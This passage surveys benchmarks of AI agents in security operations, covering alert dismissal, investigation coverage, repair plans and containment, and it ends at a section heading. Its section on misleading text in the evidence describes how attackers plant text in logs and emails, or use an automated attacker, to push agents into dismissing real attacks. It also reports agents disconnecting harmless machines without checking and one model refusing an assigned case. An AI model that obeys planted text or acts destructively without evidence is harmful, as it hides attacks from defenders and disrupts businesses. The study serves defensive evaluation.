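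In the payroll case, a tester might give the agent only the laptop's records. The best possible answer would describe the email, the program, the connection to the outside address, and perhaps the logon to the server. The test would not cover whether the program ran on the server, so an agent that would have checked the server next would score the same as one that would have closed the case.

Deciding when to stop is also easier when the evidence is limited and every question has an answer. GPT-4o gave up on 26% of SIABench's questions, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up on fewer than 2%. Persistence makes sense when an answer is sure to exist, but in a SOC it could keep an agent searching for a third infected machine that isn't there. SentinelLABS would prefer tests in which asking for more data has a downside and "I don't know, let me check" can be the best response.

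## Tests of the decision to dismiss or escalate an alert

Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH to test whether an agent can decide if an alert is harmless, a decision that ExCyTIn-Bench and Boss of the SOC never require. Unlike SIABench's triage task, ALERT-BENCH supplies only the alert, so the agent has to find the evidence itself.

### Four days of logs, replayed

The logs come from a 2022 collection by the Austrian Institute of Technology. According to *DeepChronos* (2026), the collection covers eight simulated company networks, each with four to six days of ordinary activity and one multi-phase attack. Tsegai and colleagues replayed one network's logs in their original order through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, whose detection rules raised alerts. They also loaded alerts from Suricata, a program that monitors network traffic. An alert counts as attack-related if it matches an event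 the institute labelled as part of the attack; otherwise it counts as benign.

The researchers chose the network with the fewest alerts so that running several agents on it would be practical. They then drew a sample of 1,247 alerts that roughly preserved the original mix.

| Detection rule | Attack-related | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Web-server error | 187 | 0 |
| Repeated web-server errors from one source | 33 | 0 |
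| Start of an encrypted connection | 3 | 273 |
| Successful login to a mailbox | 0 | 433 |
| General network-detection event | 0 | 275 |
| Antivirus database update | 0 | 25 |
| 14 other rules | 2 | 16 |

The two rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack-related alerts and no benign ones. A scanner that guesses page names causes many such errors, but so do broken links and mistyped addresses on ordinary websites, and this sample has none of those. A rule that escalated every web-server error and dismissed everything else would find 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The agents could not know this, since they saw one alert at a time without its label, but the test never penalises them for being suspicious of web-server errors.

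The share of alerts related to real attacks also depends on the product that raises them. In alert data from the same institute, *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) counts 7,661 attack-related alerts among 23,116 from Wazuh, but 44 among 9,186 from Suricata.

The agent has five operations for investigating. It can fetch alerts by rule, machine and time; search security events for an entity; count alerts by a chosen field; look for spikes and rare combinations; and look up which machine an identifier belongs to.

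### Five ways to organise the same model

Tsegai and colleagues ran every alert through five agents, all based on GPT-4.1 (April 2025):

- **Direct-Prompt** makes up to three tool calls and then decides.
- **ReAct** makes up to five calls and chooses each one after reading the last result.
- **Self-Consistency** runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict.
- **Self-Refine** investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision.
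- **Chain-of-Verification (CoVe)** investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before it settles on a decision.

The counts in the table follow from the rates that they report.

| Approach | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | Share missed | Benign alerts escalated (of 1,022) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 | 40.4% | 1 | 0.744 |
| ReAct | 116 | 51.6% | 15 | 0.625 |
| Self-Consistency | 122 | 54.2% | 3 | 0.622 |
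| Self-Refine | 115 | 51.1% | 65 | 0.550 |
| CoVe | 158 | 70.2% | 69 | 0.371 |

F1 combines precision and recall as follows:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Direct-Prompt escalated 135 alerts, of which 134 were attack-related. Its precision is 134/135 = 0.9926 and its recall is 134/225 = 0.5956, so its F1 is 2 × 0.9926 × 0.5956 / 1.5882 = 0.744. This is below the ordinary average of the two, 0.794, because F1 gives more weight to the lower value, here recall.

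Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, performed best and used the fewest tokens, about 5,000 per alert, compared with 28,000 for Self-Consistency and 33,000 for CoVe.

The 40% miss rate is less serious than it sounds because most of the attack alerts came from a few noisy activities. Directory enumeration, in which an attacker guesses the names of folders and pages on a web server, accounts for 126 of the attack alerts, of which Direct-Prompt escalated 86. Scanning for flaws in WordPress sites accounts for another 94, of which it escalated 47. A SOC that received these 133 escalated alerts would be unlikely to overlook the scans. The same miss rate would be much more dangerous for an attack that raised only one alert.

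The five agents often missed different attack alerts. Of the 225, only 32 were caught by all five, and 26 were missed by all five. A SOC that escalated an alert whenever at least one agent chose to escalate it would catch 199, or 88%. It would also send analysts 143 benign alerts, and its F1 would be about 0.70, slightly worse than Direct-Prompt's.

### When a search finds nothing

Tsegai and colleagues then read the transcripts for signs of what went wrong. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, and 30.3% when at least one did. Direct-Prompt's figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. More empty searches also seemed to make escalation less likely. ReAct escalated 86.5% of the attack alerts for which every search found something, but only 11.9% of those with two empty searches.

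A search can come back empty during a real attack if it uses the wrong terms, log or time window. Suppose an agent wants to know whether a program on a payroll clerk's laptop spread to a server. If the program spread by some route other than email, searching the email log for its name will find nothing, even though the server's process records would show it running. An empty result is evidence against an attack only if the search would probably have found something in a real one.

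Most searches in ALERT-BENCH did not meet that condition. Across the five approaches, the agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after retrieving no records, and 211 of these (18.4%) were attack-related, compared with 18.0% of the whole sample. Finding no records was therefore not evidence that an alert was harmless, although the agents treated it as such.

It is less certain that empty results caused the dismissals. Some attacks may leave few traces and also trigger alerts that look harmless, which an agent would dismiss whatever its searches returned. An agent that already leans towards dismissal may search carelessly and so find nothing. Tsegai and colleagues use the benign alerts as a control, because retrieving records changed their dismissal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points. But the agents dismissed nearly all benign alerts anyway, so the rate had little room to rise. A stronger test would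 run the same agent twice on each alert and hide the search results in one of the runs.

The five agents made 602 wrong dismissals, and in 391 of them the agent had retrieved at least one record, so empty searches also can't explain most of the errors.

Agents in other fields also handle empty results badly. *SilentProbe* (2026) studied agents that query online data services, and 94 of its 192 runs ended on a search that returned no rows. The agent tried a different search value in only 11 of those 94 runs, and never recovered any data that way. Most of the final answers hedged, which an agent in ALERT-BENCH can't do because it must either dismiss the alert or escalate it.

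### Why self-review made things worse

Self-Refine and CoVe ask the model to check its decision in the same conversation. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but overturned 79 right ones, and its F1 fell from 0.665 to 0.550. CoVe corrected 25 and overturned 132, and its F1 fell from 0.669 to 0.371. Self-Refine mainly added false escalations, which rose from 8 to 65, while CoVe missed more real attacks, with correct escalations falling from 121 to 67. In 74 of the 95 decisions changed under Self-Refine, the model had retrieved no new records, so it was reinterpreting evidence it already had.

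Both reviews picked out errors to some extent, although these totals don't show it. Before its review, Self-Refine had 1,130 right decisions and 117 wrong ones. It overturned 7% of the right ones and 14% of the wrong ones. CoVe overturned 12% and 21%. But when right decisions outnumber wrong ones by almost ten to one, even a low rate of needless changes outweighs the repairs. Self-Refine would have had to repair more than two-thirds of its errors to offset the right decisions it overturned.

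This also resolves an apparent conflict with *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026), which found that open models shown their own answers kept over 90% of the right ones. Self-Refine did harm even though it kept 93% of its right decisions.

One possible remedy is to run the review in a fresh conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites research in which models failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors that appeared to come from someone else. However, a reviewer in a fresh conversation may still be influenced by the answer it reads. In Zhang and Shrestha's main experiments, one model reviewed another's answer and often adopted its mistakes. Even when the reviewer was the stronger model and could solve the question alone, it corrected the other model's mistake only 40% of the time.

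### Searching no harder before a dismissal

Because a wrongly dismissed alert may never be reviewed again, an agent should search more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. The five agents did not do this, making 0.86 to 1.25 times as many tool calls before a dismissal as before an escalation, depending on the approach. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Part of that gap is expected, since agents often escalate because they have found records.

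Newer models also stop too early in other kinds of work. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as issuing refunds. In 175 of the cases, the correct response was to investigate, find a reason not to act, and stop. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did this 59–66% of the time, depending on the surrounding software. The same agents were right at least 94% of the time when they only had to judge a proposed action, without investigating.

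### A challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed a remedy called AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), which divides the work among several agents:

1. The Strategist chooses the searches, up to five per round, and commits to a verdict with the evidence for it. An ordinary program runs the searches and adds the results to a permanent record, with empty results marked as such.
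2. The Adversary reads the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for contradictions, unsupported claims and missing evidence.
3. The Judge weighs both sides and either gives the final verdict or names the missing evidence and orders another round. There can be three rounds in all.

The Judge applies a higher standard for dismissing an alert than for escalating it. It can escalate if there is concrete evidence of malicious activity, but it can dismiss only if there is a positive reason to think the activity is harmless or if the investigation was thorough enough to justify closing the alert.

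In one run, the alert was a successful login to an employee's mailbox. The Strategist found seven logins from one address in three minutes and proposed escalating the alert. The Adversary objected that no login had failed or come from outside the company, and that a mail program that keeps reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge dismissed the alert, which was benign.

On the same 1,247 alerts, again with GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 7 of the attack alerts (3.1%) and wrongly escalated 12 benign ones. Its precision was 0.948, its recall 0.969 and its F1 0.958. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the five earlier approaches. This increase is mostly desirable, because 18.0% of the alerts were attack-related. AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert, while the cheapest earlier approach cost less than 2 cents. For a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, AIDA would cost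 about $930 more per day.

AIDA's searches also improved. It retrieved at least one record for every attack alert, and it made about twice as many tool calls before dismissing an alert as before escalating one (4.79 versus 2.27).

### Which part of AIDA does the work?

The debate between the agents, the most distinctive part of AIDA, cut false escalations from 43 to 12 but didn't reduce the miss rate. The Judge overruled the Strategist on 31 alerts, each time correctly dismissing an alert that the Strategist had escalated. It never reversed the dismissal of an attack alert, so the Strategist's own verdicts missed the same seven attack alerts as the finished system. The miss rate had already fallen from 40.4% to 3.1% before the Adversary was involved. With GPT-4.1, the Judge never asked for a second round.

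Tsegai and colleagues removed parts of AIDA in a smaller experiment with 300 of the alerts, 54 of them attack-related.

| Version | Attack alerts found (of 54) | Benign alerts escalated (of 246) | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 50 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 51 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 52 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

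The Strategist alone found as many attack alerts as the full system and used less than a fifth of the tokens. Performance dropped when the Adversary made the final decision instead of the Judge, and this is the only difference from the full system that is unlikely to be due to chance. A security operations center that cares mainly about missed attacks could reasonably run the Strategist alone and accept a few more false alarms.

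The Strategist's instructions are a likely reason it did so much better than ReAct, which used the same model and the same searches. They tell it to treat dismissal as the riskier decision, to try other searches when the first ones find little, and not to take a lack of corroborating events as evidence that an alert is benign. They also say that for scanning, the alert's own contents, such as the requested page, may be the only sign of an attack. This is good advice in general, but it is particularly suited to this test, in which 220 of the 225 attack alerts come from scans of a website. Giving ReAct the same instructions would show how much of the improvement comes from them, but the published experiments do not include that comparison.

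The test also favours AIDA because the researchers designed AIDA in response to errors on the same 1,247 alerts they used to test it. They adjusted the agents' instructions using 170 other alerts, which guards against fitting the wording to particular test cases, but those alerts came from the same network and attack as the test alerts.

The sample provides little evidence about later stages of an attack. Only five attack alerts came from anything other than web scanning, and AIDA missed four of them. The one it caught was one of two about privilege escalation, in which an attacker who is already inside a machine gains greater control of it. Five alerts are too few to support a conclusion, but they include the ones a SOC most needs to catch.

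### A second network and other models

The best evidence against overfitting comes from a test on another of the institute's eight networks. Tsegai and colleagues kept AIDA's instructions unchanged and tested it on 337 alerts, 20 of which came from an attack that included password cracking, remote commands and data theft as well as scanning. AIDA found 19 of the 20 and wrongly escalated two benign alerts, for an F1 of 0.927.

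This held-out test is encouraging, but it included only 20 attack alerts, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 76% to 99%. The researchers report no scores for the five simpler approaches on this network, so it is unclear whether AIDA's advantage would be as large there. Both networks also come from the same institute and use similar software.

The one miss illustrates that debate can't make up for missing evidence. The Strategist searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once during a long scan, so the search returned only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge worked from the same incomplete evidence and agreed to dismiss the alert. A wider search by time or by source might have revealed the other requests.

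AIDA's performance also depends heavily on the model. On the 300-alert subset, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1 with an F1 of 0.952. Two much larger open models, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.717 and 0.656. Gemma 4 31B caught every attack alert, but its precision was only 0.635.

Newer models can still dismiss real attacks, though they might need less help than GPT-4.1, which was more than a year old when Tsegai and colleagues published their results. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested two Gemini models in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. The model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it. Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 32.7 to 3.3 a day, but it also closed 21 of the 59 alerts that showed part of an attack. The smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed 31. A Gemini 4 agent that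 could run its own searches still closed 18 of 46 such alerts.

Several alerts sometimes pointed to the same attack, so closing one alert didn't always hide the attack. Even so, Gemini 4 left 12 of the 39 detected attacks with no open alert. These figures come from a single simulated two-day period.

Canale also tried using a program outside the model to enforce a higher standard for dismissal. The program let flash-lite close an alert only if the model stated a confidence of at least 0.9 and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. Flash-lite then closed 17 attack alerts instead of 31, but false alarms rose from 2.7 to 7.3 a day. AIDA instead relies on the Judge to follow its instructions, which is more flexible but gives a SOC less of a guarantee.

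Other tests show the opposite imbalance. In Jajodia and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini classified 34 of the 80 false alarms as real attacks when given the network traffic. The agent in *SIR-Bench* (2026) recognised 97.1% of real attacks but only 73.4% of false alarms. Language models evidently have no general tendency to dismiss too much or too little, so a SOC would have to measure both kinds of error on its own alerts, with the model and instructions it planned to use.

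### Choosing from a list of queries

A simpler way to avoid empty investigations is to write good searches in advance. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov did this in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2025), using an earlier collection of logs from the same Austrian institute. They took two half-hour extracts from a single web server, one during an attack that included password guessing and the other from a quiet period. They then imagined an alert whose only text was "Suspicious behaviour".

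The investigation starts with a fixed query that summarises the network alerts in the extract. A model then chooses up to four more queries from a prepared list, such as the most frequent alert types or the busiest source addresses. It can add one query of its own, and it must search the text logs for keywords such as "failure". A program runs the queries, a second call to the model summarises the results, and a third gives a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain. The third call can also send the case back once for more evidence.

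In the baseline, the model gave a verdict from the alert and the opening summary alone. Eilertsen and colleagues ran each version 100 times on each extract with four inexpensive models. The table shows the share of correct verdicts.

| Model | Attack: baseline | Attack: workflow | Quiet period: baseline | Quiet period: workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 94% | 14% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 81% | 100% | 52% |
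| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 95% | 63% | 85% |

Averaged over the models, accuracy on the attack rose from 0% in the baseline to 92.5%. Many of the baseline's failures were answers of "uncertain", which is a sensible response to an alert with almost no information. GPT-5-mini gave that answer every time and Claude 3 Haiku gave it 99 times. Only Gemma confidently called the attack benign in every run. The comparison therefore shows that models judge better with evidence than without it, but not that a prepared list of queries works better than letting an agent write its own.

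The 100 runs also repeat the same two cases, so they measure how consistently a model judges those cases, not how often it would be right about new alerts. The attack was easy for this workflow because the logs contained 286 failed logins for a single user, and the model's instructions were to look for repeated login failures and search for words like "failure".

GPT-5-mini's results show why accuracy is a poor summary when a model can answer "uncertain". It labeled the attack malicious in all 100 runs and the quiet period uncertain in all 100, so it distinguished the two perfectly, with no false positives. But if the SOC sends uncertain cases to an analyst, GPT-5-mini would not have closed any alerts.

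## Replayed incidents: findings beyond the alert and the response

An agent can sometimes reach the right verdict without investigating. If alerts about stolen cloud credentials usually turn out to be real, an agent can reword the alert, call it an attack and be right most of the time. *SIR-Bench*, built by Amazon Web Services (AWS) researchers in April 2026, calls this alert parroting. In the payroll case, an agent that reported only "a suspicious sign-in to the clerk's account from abroad" would be parroting. An agent that reported the program on the payroll server must have searched for it. The benchmark therefore scores the verdict and also counts the facts that an agent could not have taken from the alert.

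### From 129 incidents to 794 cases

The researchers took 129 patterns from AWS's incident records, after removing customers' details. For each pattern, a program builds a cloud environment like the original, with machines, storage and user roles, and carries out the attack from a separate AWS account. The attack steps run in their original order, but faster, and AWS's ordinary activity log records them.

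A language model then wrote variations on each case, with different names, regions, times and sometimes techniques. Engineers reviewed all the variations and rejected about 15%. The final set has 475 attacks and 319 false alarms, which are legitimate activity that looks suspicious, such as an administrator's work or storage that its owner made public on purpose. Each pattern has about six cases, and an agent that solves one will probably solve the others, so the set is less varied than 794 unrelated cases would be.

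Five security engineers labelled the cases. The program first matched each attack step to the log records it had produced. The engineers then added findings that take some inference, and removed any that nobody could reasonably get from the logs. A finding counts as new if it meets three conditions:

- It does not appear in the alert.
- It is independent evidence for or against an attack.
- The agent has to query a tool to discover it.

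Experts don't fully agree on what a good investigation should find. When two engineers each listed the new findings for the same case, an average of 81.3% of the distinct items appeared on both lists.

### Right verdicts, partial investigations

In the attack cases, the AWS agent nearly always concluded correctly that an attack had happened, but it covered only 41.9% of the new findings that the engineers expected. It made an average of 5.67 new findings per case. The verdict rates in the table are averages over ten runs.

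| Type of case | Attacks recognised | False alarms rejected | Expected new findings covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 99.3% | 61.0% | 35.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 97.3% | 76.8% | 41.9% |
| Misconfiguration | 94.0% | 82.7% | 25.2% |
| Malicious file execution | 96.3% | 47.8% | 18.0% |
| Overall, as reported | 97.1% | 73.4% | 41.9% |

Some of the overall figures don't follow from the rows above them. The four rejection rates imply that about 219 of the 319 false alarms were rejected, or 68.7%. The overall coverage of 41.9% equals that of the best category, although the other three are lower. The average weighted by the number of attacks would be about 34%, so the true coverage is probably lower than reported. The paper also reports that 68.4% of cases had at least five new findings but only 64.6% had at least three, which is impossible.

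The poor coverage of malicious files is partly due to missing logs, because AWS's activity log doesn't show what happens inside a machine.

The researchers tested only their own agent and don't name the model behind it, so it is unclear whether another agent would do better. They compare it with experienced analysts, who recognise about 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. But those figures come from day-to-day work on other alerts, done under time pressure. No analyst worked through the 794 cases, and there is no human figure for new findings.

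### The combined score

The paper also combines the two verdict rates into one score. If D is the share of attacks recognised and R the share of false alarms rejected, the printed formula is

score = 10 × D × R / (9 × D + R)

With D = 0.971 and R = 0.734, this gives 0.75, but the paper reports 0.942. Swapping D and R in the denominator, to make it D + 9 × R, gives 0.94. The researchers evidently used this version, because it also produces their human score of 0.86 from the midpoints of the analysts' ranges.

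The difference determines which mistake counts more. The second version can be rewritten as 10 / (9/D + 1/R), which gives recognising attacks nine times as much weight as rejecting false alarms. The printed version reverses those weights, and under it the analysts would score 0.76, slightly ahead of the agent.

The researchers deliberately weighted missed attacks more heavily, which is reasonable, but the weighting can reward an agent that few SOCs would want. An agent that recognised every attack but rejected only 40% of false alarms would score 0.87, just above the analysts. For every 10,000 harmless alerts, it would escalate 6,000, compared with about 2,500 for the analysts. The two separate rates are more useful than the combined score because they let each SOC decide how many false alarms it can handle.

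### Matching findings by their words

The scoring program compares the agent's findings with the expected ones using ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. It counts a score above 0.42 as a match. The researchers first tried using a language model to judge matches, but engineers often disagreed with its decisions.

Word overlap is fast and repeatable, but it ignores meaning. Suppose the expected finding is "The program ran on the payroll server". An agent that wrote "There is no evidence that the program ran on the payroll server" would score about 0.74 and get credit for the opposite conclusion. An agent that wrote "Malware executed on the wages machine" would score about 0.31 and get no credit, even though it means roughly the same thing as the expected finding.

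The program agreed with engineers on 91.3% of matches, so such cases can't be very common in the sample the engineers checked. The researchers chose the 0.42 threshold because it gave the best agreement with those engineers' decisions, so agreement on new reports could be lower. An agent with a different writing style might also score differently for the same investigation.

A separate LLM judge checks whether the evidence supports the verdict. It assumes that no attack took place unless the agent presents concrete evidence beyond the alert. This is a sensible defence against agents that confidently restate the alert, but it tests claims of an attack more strictly than dismissals. An agent that searches badly, finds nothing and dismisses the alert has reached the conclusion the judge assumes by default. The paper gives no separate figure for how often the judge's rulings match engineers'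 judgements.

### Investigating a compromised machine

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to plan the repair as well as investigate the attack. The researchers, from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, broke into ten of their own cloud machines and copied the disks. An agent gets one disk copy, the alerts from a security product, and the results of scans for software flaws and unsafe settings. It then writes reports on the attack and plans the repair.

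Experts divided the task into 280 checkpoints. Each checkpoint is worth up to three points for detection: one for finding the problem, one for citing evidence and one for linking the problem to the right cause. Up to two more points are given for the repair plan, one for a correct fix and one for a complete fix. Wang and colleagues tested 23 models with the same surrounding software.

By design, only 30–40% of the attacker's actions raised an alert, so the agent has to find the rest on the disk. The paper has no separate scores for alerted and silent actions, but its results by type of problem approximate that split. The table averages these results over the 23 models and includes a conventional disk scanner for comparison.

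| Type of problem | Detection, agents | Repair plan, agents | Detection, scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' files, programs and connections | 75.4% | 46.7% | 43.6% |
| Persistence (ways to keep access) | 58.8% | 36.7% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe settings | 69.1% | 55.3% | 20.7% |
| Software flaws | 63.3% | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| Quality of the investigation and response | 59.9% | 31.8% | not scored |

Attackers' programs and connections tend to raise alerts, while persistence is often a small change to a file that has no effect until the machine restarts or someone logs in. The 17-point gap in detection therefore suggests that agents are better at following alerts than at searching on their own. The comparison is imperfect because some of the persistence also raised alerts.

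One machine allows a more direct comparison. The attacker had set up a scheduled task, which raised an alert, and changed a file that runs at login, which raised none. All 23 models found the task, but only eight found the changed file. The attacker had also left behind a password-guessing tool, and 22 models got no points for it.

Agents do find some attacker actions that trigger no alert. On another machine, the only alerts were about a remote-control connection, yet all 23 models found the login key that the attacker had added. Adding a key is a well-known step in that kind of attack, so the models probably knew to look for it. They seem to be weakest when they have neither an alert nor a familiar attack pattern to guide them.

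Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average scores, with 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for repair. But it refused to work on one of the ten machines, which contained a self-spreading program, and its averages exclude that machine. Counting the refusal as a zero would lower its detection score to 71.1% and put it eighth. The lower figure is arguably fairer, because a SOC would get no report when the model refused.

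### Repair plans that stop halfway

Every model scored lower on repair than on detection. GPT-5.5 had the largest gap, with 70.7% for detection and 36.0% for repair. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to incomplete plans rather than wrong ones. An agent typically recommends stopping the malicious program and deleting its file, but leaves out changing the stolen passwords, blocking the outgoing connection or checking that the business's own service still works. In the payroll case, a plan that removed the program from both machines but left the clerk's password unchanged would let the attacker sign in again.

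The scoring probably understates the agents' ability somewhat. A plan earns the point for completeness only if it includes checks, special cases and side effects, but under the basic instructions for the Linux machines, agents only have to produce a structured, prioritised plan. An agent that proposed every correct fix without mentioning any checks would get 50%.

An experiment with written procedures supports this reading. Wang and colleagues gave some models a guide to how their incident team works, with templates for the reports and repair plans but no details of the test machines. On one machine, GPT-5.4's repair score rose from 26% to 83%. An increase that large suggests the model could already work out many of the fixes but had lacked instructions on what the plan should contain.

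The guide also improved detection in some cases. Claude Opus 4.7's score on persistence rose from 68% to 88%. On two machines, however, GLM-5.1's detection scores fell by 11 and 12 percentage points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model stopped looking when it reached the end of the guide's categories.

Three of the 23 models under test also served as judges and graded the reports. They didn't noticeably favour models from their own developers. A security expert regraded a sample without seeing their scores, and the average difference was only 0.15 points per checkpoint. The grades therefore seem to reliably assess what the plans contain. Nobody carried out the plans, so a command that looked right but would fail on the actual machine could still have earned full marks.

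### Acting before checking

Containment means stopping an attack from spreading, for example by disconnecting a machine, blocking a web domain or resetting an account. Unnecessary containment can do damage, because disconnecting the wrong server interrupts whatever the business uses it for. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tests whether agents take these actions carefully.

In each simulated incident, an attacker starts with a phishing email, then steals credentials, moves to other machines and finally steals data. The agent has 15 steps to read logs, alerts and emails, take containment actions and submit a report. The attack continues while the agent investigates. A program scores the agent's actions, regardless of how the agent describes them in its report. Barnes tested four models on 40 incidents each.

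| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment action | Actions taken after checking trusted evidence | Average step of first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 (100%) | 33 (82.5%) | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 (92.5%) | 26 (65%) | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 30 (75%) | 23 (57.5%) | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 (62.5%) | 18 (45%) | 39.2% | 10.6 |

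Whenever the agents acted, they identified the real threat, but they also often acted against harmless targets, taking a little over four wrong actions for every ten correct ones. In three of the four cases, they took most of their actions without first retrieving trusted evidence about the target.

Barnes considers Claude Sonnet 4.5 more restrained than GPT-5.2 because it waited longer and made mistakes in fewer incidents. But Sonnet took no action in 15 of the 40 incidents. When it did act, it took a wrong action in 72% of incidents, compared with 82.5% for GPT-5.2 and 70% for DeepSeek 3.2. Most of its lower error rate therefore came from acting less often, not from choosing its targets better. The differences are also uncertain because each model was tested on only 40 incidents. Sonnet made mistakes in 45% of them, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

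*Frontier security agents lack restraint* (Barnes, 2026) extends the results to eight models, which took at least one wrong action in 45–97.5% of incidents. Every incident includes a real attack that somebody should contain, so the paper is misleading when it describes these as incidents that the agents should have left alone. The agents may also have taken several right actions in the same incidents.

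Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked evidence before 72.2% of its actions, the highest share of the eight models, but still took a wrong action in 92.5% of incidents. Looking up a machine before disconnecting it does little good if the agent misreads or ignores the records. *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index*, an online leaderboard, still ranks models by how often they check evidence, but it shows the harm from wrong actions beside that score.

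OpenSec's overall reward is a poor guide too. A correct action earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 0.5 and every step costs 0.1. If p is the chance that an action is correct, taking it changes the score on average by

p − 0.5 × (1 − p) − 0.1 = 1.5p − 0.6

This is positive whenever p is above 40%, so an agent can gain points by disconnecting a machine that is more likely harmless than not. Because penalties are capped, the agent loses even fewer points for further mistakes. It also loses no points for letting the attack continue. DeepSeek 3.2 had the highest reward of the four models despite taking wrong actions in 65% of incidents. Barnes warns against using the reward alone to decide whether to deploy an agent.

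The penalty also ignores how much damage an action does. Disconnecting the payroll server on payday would do far more harm than disconnecting the clerk's laptop. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, in which the agent must cite evidence such as log records, weigh data security against availability and business continuity, and predict what would happen if it did nothing. A tester would still need human results for comparison, which OpenSec lacks. Some wrong actions may be acceptable when an attack is spreading quickly.

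### Misleading text in the evidence

Attackers write some of the text that a SOC has to read. They choose the wording of a phishing email and often the names of their files, so they can include text meant to influence a language model, which researchers call prompt injection. An analyst's agent can't just avoid such text, because it may be part of the evidence.

Barnes put misleading text in every OpenSec incident and counted an attack as successful if the agent acted on a detail that appeared only there. Obvious commands worked 0–7% of the time, depending on the model, and text that fitted the security context worked 15–25%. These rates are well below the share of incidents with wrong actions, so most of the wrong containment seems to have had other causes. Barnes didn't run the same incidents without the text, so the test can't show how much it contributed overall.

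Dai and Guerra-Manzanares (2026), in *StateFence*, gave four models security cases with and without planted text in places such as logs, support tickets and the agent's saved notes. When the task was to judge how severe an alert was, the planted text turned a right answer into a wrong one in 19–25% of the pairs. Their broader measure of attack success is less informative because it includes cases that the model got wrong without the planted text. For Claude Opus 4.5, that measure was 53%, but the planted text turned a right answer into a wrong one in only 22% of the pairs.

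Response recommendations were more robust than severity ratings, with the models failing on 6–12.5% of the response cases when text was planted. The two tasks aren't directly comparable, though, because a severity rating had to match exactly, while a response passed if it included at least one suitable action and no unsafe ones.

Plausible explanations can be more effective than commands. In Canale's simulated company, text that told the model to dismiss an alert changed the outcome of one case for Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and none for Gemini 4. Canale then let an automated attacker write innocent-sounding explanations for its activity, see the verdict and try again. Flash-lite dismissed 22% of the attacks it had not already dismissed after one attempt, and 56% within eight. For Gemini 4, the figure was 17% after one attempt and still 17% within four. Instructing the agent to treat all evidence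 as data doesn't solve this problem, because the agent can follow that instruction and still believe a false explanation. It has to check the explanation against another source, as an analyst would ask the clerk whether the foreign sign-in happened on a business trip.

Deleting suspicious text is not a good general defence either. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares found that it made severity judgements worse for all four models, probably because it removed useful context along with the planted text. A broad filter also did badly when the task was to list indicators, because it deleted some of the indicators the agent was supposed to report. Their own method uses different rules for each task and reduced failures on severity to 5–12.5%. But some of those rules directly set the severity for kinds of evidence that appear in the test, so the method might do worse on unfamiliar attacks.

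Limiting what the model may decide is a more promising defence. When Canale's confidence and risk limits were applied to flash-lite's dismissals, the attacker's success rate within eight attempts fell from 56% to 30%. In a complete system that also sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, the attacker hid none of the seven attacks it tried to hide, though seven is a small sample.

Human review provides less protection than it might seem to. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) points out that when there is a lot of evidence, a model may read material that the human examiner never opens. The examiner may then approve a conclusion without seeing the text that influenced it. To catch the mistake, the examiner would have to go back to the original records, which takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

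## Reconstructing a whole attack with cited evidence

Even after correctly identifying the payroll server, a security team can't close the case until it knows every machine and account the attacker reached, because an attacker who keeps access to one of them can come back. The team also needs to know the order of events. If the foreign sign-in came before the phishing email, the email can't have exposed the clerk's password, and the team has to look for another leak.

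Most tests check single answers or, like SIR-Bench, count new findings without checking how they fit together. Two benchmarks from 2026 require an agent to reconstruct the whole attack. In *DiagChain*, from August, the agent submits an ordered list of the attacker's steps with evidence for each. A month later, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *APTInvestBench* whether an agent could start from three doubtful leads and cite enough records to prove what the attacker did.

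### Building a chain of steps

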